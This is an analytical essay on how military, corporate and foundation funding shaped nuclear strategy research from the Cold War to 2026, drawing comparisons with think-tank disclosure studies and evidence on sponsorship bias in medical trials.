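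Planners defended leaving out fire damage by saying that fire was too unpredictable. It depends on the weather, what is in the buildings, and how close together they stand. This is a reasonable argument for a small bomb, and a cautious planner might prefer to count only the damage he was sure of. Eden sided with physicists who thought that large bombs would start so many fires at once that the damage would be about as predictable as blast damage. She also pointed out that blast had been hard to predict until the government spent years learning how.

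Money can also explain the omission of fire. Counting fire damage would have reduced the number of bombs that SAC needed, so the Air Force had a reason not to count it. In November 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, criticised the first joint war plan because it measured damage by blast alone and left out fires and fallout. He was a chemist on the White House staff and had no stake in the size of the bomber force.

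But the motive fits the 1950s much better than the 1940s, when the habit began. In the 1940s the Air Force had few atomic bombs and wanted to convince Congress that they would be decisive. When the Navy said in 1949 that the bombs would do little harm, the Air Force could have made an excellent reply by citing the burning of Hiroshima. If it had chosen its methods to suit its budget, it would probably have counted fire damage in 1949 and stopped counting it later.

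Military money also paid for the attempt to correct the mistake. In the 1980s the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, funded research on fire by Harold Brode, a physicist known for his blast calculations at RAND. By the early 1990s he and his colleagues had a method that was usable by planners, who came close to adopting it but did not. The Air Force's interest may help explain why the old practice lasted so long, but Eden's account better explains how it started and what kind of knowledge was missing.

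Money still played a part in her account. An organisation can keep up a routine for decades only if it keeps paying people who know how to perform it. The Air Force kept paying for expertise on blast, and it did not need to discourage anyone from studying fire.

Routines also helped planners avoid thinking about the results of their work. In *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, Eden (2020) described the officers who updated the detailed plans in a basement near Omaha. They knew many civilians would die, but said civilians were "not objective to" the plan, meaning nobody was aiming at them. An official told her in 1988 that after long enough at this work people "have to stop thinking about what executing one of those options really means."

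Eden thought careers mattered here as well. A full military career takes at least twenty years, and an officer who questions orders cannot easily start again with another employer. This would discourage officers from asking whether a plan was lawful or sane. But it does not explain why the planners counted blast and ignored fire, because an officer could propose a better way of calculating damage without refusing to carry out the plan.

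### Did military money distort research or add to it?

Historians have had a similar argument about American science as a whole. In a mid-1980s article, Paul Forman argued that military money had paid for more physics and had also changed what physicists studied. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Stuart Leslie extended the argument in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), a history of military research at MIT and Stanford.

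Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger criticised Leslie's book in reviews. As Hounshell summarises them, they accepted that both universities had grown quickly on Cold War money, but thought Leslie had not shown that the money pulled science away from a "true" or "natural" path. They believed the armed services had mostly paid for more of the research that scientists were already inclined to do.

The two sides may be describing the same growth. Suppose a physics department has ten professors and the Navy pays for six more, who all work on radar. If the original ten carry on as before, the Navy has added to physics. If four of them switch to radar because it has better equipment and more students, the Navy has also redirected physics. A historian who counts only the radar papers will see a boom in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the historian has to follow the original ten and guess what they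 would have done without the Navy.

This is even harder for nuclear strategy, because the subject hardly existed before the armed services began to pay for it, so it had no earlier direction for the money to change. RAND's mathematics fits Kevles's and Geiger's accounts fairly well. Methods such as dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed at RAND for problems with many successive decisions, proved useful far outside the Air Force.

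The history of fire damage supports both sides. The Air Force's engineers learned a great deal that was new about blast, but the government still understood fire very poorly, even though it could be more destructive. Forman would presumably call that a distortion, although no engineer had to falsify a result or even study something he found uninteresting.

The economist Seymour Melman and his supporters made a broader version of Forman's complaint. They thought that military spending drew firms away from civilian markets and left too little money for peaceful research. If it diverted engineers, it may also have diverted people who could have studied disarmament, but nobody can measure how much they would otherwise have written.

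### Reasons for decisions already taken

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubted what all these critics assumed, that it mattered what the strategists said. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), a history of intellectuals and American foreign policy, he argued that strategists' ideas had rarely caused officials to do anything. In his view, officials usually decided for political reasons and used the experts afterwards to explain their decisions to the public or to themselves.

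Thomas Powers, a writer on intelligence and nuclear weapons, had made a similar point in the 1985 letters in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the military had always kept the real war plans to itself. In his view, the strategists mainly influenced secretaries of defense, who had to tell voters "why it was safe to have weapons it was too dangerous to use."

McNamara's years in office offer some support for this view. Between 1961 and 1964 he moved from counterforce to assured destruction, but his plans for missiles and submarines changed much less than his reasons for them. If he had based his policy on the analysis, those plans should have changed more when he changed his mind.

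The basing study is harder for Kuklick to explain. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Wohlstetter said that SAC adopted the study's main recommendation in a new emergency war plan in October 1953, and that the Air Force Council endorsed it the next month. The team had given 92 briefings that year. Wohlstetter was far from neutral, and the growing Soviet arsenal was pushing the Air Force in the same direction, but officers do not usually attend so many briefings on a decision they have already made. Kuklick's argument seems stronger for grand theories of deterrence than for practical advice, such as where to refuel bombers.

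If he was right even about the theories, sponsors had less need to influence what any analyst concluded. They could wait for someone to produce a suitable argument and use it, as *Air Force* magazine did with "The Delicate Balance of Terror". The analyst could be completely honest. But questions whose answers could not help justify any policy officials were considering, including most of Rapoport's and Green's, would attract no sponsor.

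### Comparing the explanations

Five explanations could account for the gaps in the strategists' work. They predict somewhat different ones.

| Explanation | What analysts should neglect | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Questions whose answers could cost the sponsor money or influence | SAC's planners left out fire, which would have lowered the number of bombs they needed; a White House adviser objected | The habit began when counting fire would have helped the Air Force; the Navy missed the danger to bombers on the ground |
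| Selection | Questions asked mainly by people who never join or do not stay | Blackett, Rapoport and Green all worked at universities | Brodie spent fifteen years at RAND |
| Secrecy | Questions that outsiders would raise if they had the facts | Blackett could not examine the basing studies | Disarmament and the morality of bombing cities needed no secret data |
| Professional method | Whatever is hard to measure or has no established procedure | Fire, morale, politics and ethics | Planners still left out fire after Brode had found a way to calculate it |
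| Shared Cold War belief | Doubts about the Soviet threat or about deterrence, whoever pays | The double standard that Blackett described; professors who made the same assumptions as RAND | Fire, which had nothing to do with beliefs about the Soviet Union |

Of the five explanations, professional method accounts for the widest range of gaps, and it is the only one that explains the early neglect of fire well. It is not fully separate from funding, because sponsors decide which methods to pay for. The Air Force hired structural engineers because of how it meant to fight, and RAND's economists became powerful because McNamara had a use for them.

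Shared belief may have done more than money to keep people from questioning deterrence itself. Hounshell writes that many at RAND saw their mission as saving the human race, and that the more fervently they believed this, the more independent of the Air Force they became. People with such convictions could quarrel with their sponsor about bombers for years without wondering whether the Soviet Union was as dangerous as they thought. Gregg Herken, whose history of the strategists had started the 1985 argument, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the whole nuclear debate was a competition between "deeply held and often unstated beliefs".

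Of all the omissions, money seems to best explain that of complete disarmament, since every armed service and defence contractor would have lost by it. But Green cited *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and Morton Halperin, as one of the books that treated the idea with disdain, and a private foundation, the Twentieth Century Fund, had published it.

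## What do later studies show about funding and expert advice?

The strategists of the 1950s left few records of the questions they avoided. Researchers have since asked living analysts which questions they avoided. In medicine, researchers have also compared company-funded studies with similar studies that had other funding.

Of the later studies, *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris, is the closest to the strategists' own subject. Egeland and Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 leading think tanks and interviewed think tank analysts and grant managers.

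### Who paid the 45 think tanks?

Egeland and Pelopidas studied 45 top-ranked think tanks in foreign affairs and national security from around the world. They counted companies with nuclear weapons contracts, and governments that openly base their security on nuclear deterrence, as funders with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. Most NATO members have governments of this kind, although only three members have their own nuclear weapons. All 45 think tanks acknowledged taking money from at least one of these two kinds of funder.

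The interviewees described effects similar to those rewards could have had on the early strategists. Outright censorship was rare, but one analyst said that a major funder had got a whole project cancelled. Another, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt when a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons suddenly stopped paying. He was sure the reason was political, because the think tank had been questioning nuclear deterrence.

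Self-censorship was much more common. Egeland and Pelopidas report in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* that most of the analysts admitted to it and all thought it a serious problem. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. A grant manager at a company that helps to make nuclear weapons hoped that recipients would hesitate to say anything that might harm the company, and admitted having little interest in their research. In *Why British foreign policy think tanks defend the status quo*, Sinclair quotes a former grant manager at a nuclear-armed state's defence ministry who called funding potential critics "a good option" for anyone who wanted to avoid a debate.

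Egeland and Pelopidas thought that funders had most influence through "perspective filtering", which is close to what this history has called selection. Funders decide which institutions and research topics to support, and think tanks hire people whose views suit the funders. In the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas pointed out that the analysts may then be completely sincere, but the money has still affected what the public hears.

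### The missing comparison

Since all 45 think tanks took such money, Egeland and Pelopidas had no others to compare them with. If 30 of the 45 opposed nuclear disarmament, for example, nobody could tell from this sample how many would have opposed it without the money. Some institutions refuse part of this money. The Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists took nothing from nuclear weapons producers in 2020, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research* (2021). But they also attract people who already favour arms control, so comparing them with the others would not separate the effect of money from that of selection. Following the same think tank before and after it gained or lost a large grant would be more informative.

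The definition of an interested funder was also very broad. A NATO government's grant for research on trade would presumably count, just like a missile maker's grant for a report on missiles. The European Research Council funded Egeland and Pelopidas's own work. Its money comes from the European Union, most of whose members belong to NATO, so this grant too came indirectly from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

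Most of the think tanks did not publish exactly how much they received in donations, and some got only a small part of their budget from these funders. The study therefore shows that such funding was widespread, but not how much the think tanks depended on it. It also did not measure how often an analyst's conclusions changed.

The interviews are better evidence of the funders' motives than of the funding's effects. The interviewees were anonymous, and analysts who resented their funders may have been more willing to talk. But grant managers had little reason to invent motives that would discredit their own employers. They could say what they hoped to get for the money, but not whether the think tanks would have been more critical without it.

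Egeland and Pelopidas drew a harsher conclusion than this evidence supports. In the journal article, they urged readers to treat think tanks that take large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. In their shorter essay, they wrote that they valued and relied on the work of many of the same institutions, which seems a fairer judgment.

Think tanks have answered similar charges by pointing to their rules and publications. When researchers for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) found that 21 companies had given $10 million to 12 think tanks in 2020, staff at the think tanks cited their reports on arms control and their policies on intellectual independence. The researchers conceded that they had not proved influence. Chatham House's *Principles of independent research, convening and fundraising* states that the London institute always keeps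 control of its research, whoever pays for it. A representative of New America, a Washington think tank, gave a similar assurance in Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*.

Such rules can stop a funder from dictating a conclusion, and the reports on arms control show that accepting weapons makers' money does not rule out writing about the subject. But the rules do little about perspective filtering, and an analyst who quietly drops an awkward topic breaks none of them.

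### Foundations have agendas too

Private foundations gave scholars a way to study nuclear weapons without money from the Pentagon or its contractors. In 1973 the Ford Foundation, which wanted to train a new generation of arms control specialists, set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received the largest grant. The MacArthur Foundation began a larger programme in 1984. The programme's first director, Ruth Adams, helped give $133 million over seven years to 655 recipients, including Daniel Ellsberg, formerly of RAND. Some of the physicists MacArthur supported campaigned against President Reagan's missile defence programme.

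Foundations also had views about which questions were worth asking. In 2015 Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked the MacArthur Foundation to support the next stage of a project on eliminating nuclear weapons. The foundation's staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". This is clearer evidence of a funder changing a research question than almost anything in RAND's early history, even though MacArthur did not sell weapons. It may have thought that governments were more likely to use research on small arsenals than on abolition.

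Foundations can also leave a field. According to the Wilson Center, Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation stopped funding nuclear security because they saw few chances to change policy. Hewlett and MacArthur left more recently, for lack of measurable progress. Scholars who had relied on these foundations to avoid depending on governments then had to look for other funders.

The military has continued to fund some research that produces unwelcome findings. With a Defense Department grant, the political scientist Jason Lyall studied American airstrikes in Afghanistan and found that insurgent attacks became more frequent and more deadly around the bombed sites. After one of his talks, some of the audience were delighted, because the attacks were so predictable that his method could help the Air Force choose targets. They asked him to run it in almost real time, and he declined. Like Wohlstetter,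 Lyall could tell a military audience that its methods were failing, but his listeners wanted to use the finding to carry on the same mission more efficiently.

### The money in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures on American think tanks come from the Quincy Institute, which opposes what it considers an overly militarised foreign policy. Foundations linked to George Soros and Charles Koch helped start it in 2019, partly because both men wanted to end America's long wars. The institute therefore has a position to defend, but it takes its figures from the think tanks' own reports, which others can check.

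The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* covers 50 think tanks from 2019 to 2023. Foreign governments gave them at least $110 million and large defence companies at least $34.7 million. The American government gave $1.49 billion, of which more than $1.4 billion went to RAND. RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, so it avoids the conflict of interest it had at Douglas, but it still depends heavily on the department itself.

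The Quincy Institute's next count, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), covers 75 think tanks. In 2024 they received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors. The true totals are probably higher, because about 40 percent of the think tanks named no donors, and the institute counted the lowest figure when a think tank gave only a range for a donation.

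These gifts cost the companies very little. Northrop Grumman gave the most of any contractor, $1.1 million in 2024. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) puts the company's income from nuclear weapons work in 2025 at nearly $3.2 billion, about $2,900 for every dollar of those gifts. The nuclear contractors in ICAN's report also paid lobbyists in the United States and France more than $138 million in 2025. But an amount that is small for a company can pay several analysts. The Atlantic Council received $2.53 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024.

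The Quincy Institute suggested that such funding might explain why many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran in February 2026. The evidence of influence is weak because three of the institutions it criticised for promoting the war published nothing about their donors, so nobody could compare their funding with their views. The institute had also warned in its earlier report that its figures did not imply causation.

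In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a private study of an international arrangement that made it hard for the country to import armed drones. The centre's chief executive emailed the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later wrote that the study would help "push the debate in the right direction". The client clearly influenced the choice of question, but the emails do not show whether independent analysts would have reached a different answer.

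On another occasion the ambassador commented on a draft Atlantic Council report about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument.

After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Center for American Progress softened a statement between drafts. The first draft called for consequences for Saudi Arabia, while the final version asked only for the United States to reassess the relationship. The centre had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. But the change followed emails among staff, who may have had reasons other than the funding for wanting a milder statement.

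### What medicine can measure

Researchers can test the effect of money much better in medicine, because many studies test similar treatments and manufacturers support only some of those studies. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. In the pooled results, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a drug or device worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies were favourable, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would be (70 to 82, allowing for the uncertainty).

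The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often. The ratio was 0.83, though it came from only six papers and had a wide interval (0.70 to 0.98). Standard checks on the quality of the studies' methods did not explain the pattern. According to TranspariMED's (2017) summary of the review, sponsors could influence outcomes by framing the question and by selectively reporting favourable results. For example, a company might test its drug against a weak rival. Every measurement could still be accurate, as it could in a bomber study whose objective favoured one aircraft.

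The review gives less information about how much sponsored studies exaggerate. Nineteen of the papers looked at the size of the benefit, but Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers could not pool the results because they varied and the papers reported their data differently.

Cost-effectiveness studies are closer to the strategists' systems analysis, because both compare costs and benefits over many years using uncertain assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed 89 such studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Another review covered animal tests of statins. The table shows how many studies in each group reached a favourable conclusion.

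| Subject of the studies | With industry money | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness for people without cardiovascular disease | 24 of 24 | 8 of 19 |
| Cost-effectiveness for people who already have it | 30 of 30 | 14 of 16 |
| Effects in animals | 18 of 19 | 21 of 28 |

Sponsored and other studies differed most over people who were still healthy. Most of these people would never have had a heart attack even without treatment, so the value of treating them depends heavily on assumptions about risk and price. For patients who were already ill, nearly all the studies were favourable, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the "other" cost-effectiveness studies did not disclose their funding. Companies may have paid for a few of them, in which case the true difference was larger. If funding affected nuclear strategy in the same way, it would have had most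 influence where the evidence left most room for judgment, and there was little evidence about nuclear war.

Funding from an interested party does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in animal studies without industry money. Perhaps companies wanted to know whether their drugs worked before paying for expensive human trials, while university researchers needed striking results to publish. Yet the industry-funded studies more often reached conclusions that favoured the drug. The Air Force similarly had good reason to want accurate advice about whether its bombers would survive, even if it preferred flattering conclusions in public.

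The ratio of 1.27 does not estimate RAND's bias. A drug company can sell more of a drug after a favourable study, but RAND had no product to sell and would have served the Air Force badly by hiding a fatal weakness. Drug companies may also fund studies of the drugs they expect to succeed, which would produce more favourable results even if every study were fair.

The biggest difference is that doctors can count how many patients recover, while the strategists had no data from nuclear wars. The medical result could therefore overstate or understate the effect of funding on strategists. The lack of data gave sponsors more room to influence a strategist's assumptions. But it also gave an honest strategist's own beliefs more influence, so an answer that favoured the sponsor is weaker evidence that money was the cause than it would be in medicine.

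### Do the safeguards work?

Disclosure is the most popular remedy. It lets readers decide how far to trust a study, but it is less clear that it makes the study better. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials that had at least some industry money. Trials with a publicly available protocol, the full plan of the research, favoured the sponsor's treatment 90 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that openness about methods made favourable results less common.

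Disclosure rules also do little if people ignore them. Medical journals often fail to enforce theirs, and many think tank witnesses ignore the House of Representatives' requirement to report conflicts of interest. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a survey in which only 35 percent of the North American think tanks that replied disclosed their funders, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. The Brookings Institution publishes a list of its funders, but in 2023 it accepted almost $4 million from anonymous donors. The American Enterprise Institute publishes no list, although the moderator of one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

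Long, unrestricted grants should help protect a think tank from a displeased funder, as RAND's research contract did in 1962. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, an organisation that surveys the sector, told the Quincy Institute panel that how a think tank was funded affected its autonomy more than who funded it. This is plausible, but it is based on surveys and experience, not on a comparison of the advice given under different grants. A funder can also choose a think tank it already agrees with and give it an unrestricted ten-year grant.

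In early results from a 2026 survey, only 18 percent of think tanks lived mainly on core funding, which they can spend as they choose, and 70 percent worked on project grants of two years or less (On Think Tanks, *How four think tanks are adapting as core funding declines*, 2026). In the same survey, 40 percent had reserves for less than three months (On Think Tanks, *2026 State of the Sector Report*, 2026), whereas Frank Stanton had wanted RAND to have enough for a year.

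Some numerical evidence supports having several funders. Among the most-cited trials, 92 percent of those with only industry money favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 percent of those that also had other funding. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so the extra funders did not necessarily cause the difference. Funders' interests also matter more than their number. A think tank funded by five missile makers and three NATO defence ministries may still hesitate to recommend disarmament.

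The statin studies are a good argument for rival analyses. All 24 company-funded studies of healthy people were favourable, and doctors saw 11 unfavourable or neutral ones only because others also funded research. Nuclear policy has less of this competition. Egeland and Pelopidas found that funders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave the 45 think tanks far less than funders with an interest in keeping the weapons. Rival analysts also need the facts that insiders have, and outsiders like Blackett did not have them.

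A right to publish prevents a sponsor from suppressing results it dislikes. In *Cochrane in CORR*, Devji and Busse (2017) say that agreements limiting academic authors' independence are common in medicine. Their effect is hard to measure because a suppressed study leaves no published result to count. A right to publish would have helped the nuclear strategists less, because their most important work was secret.
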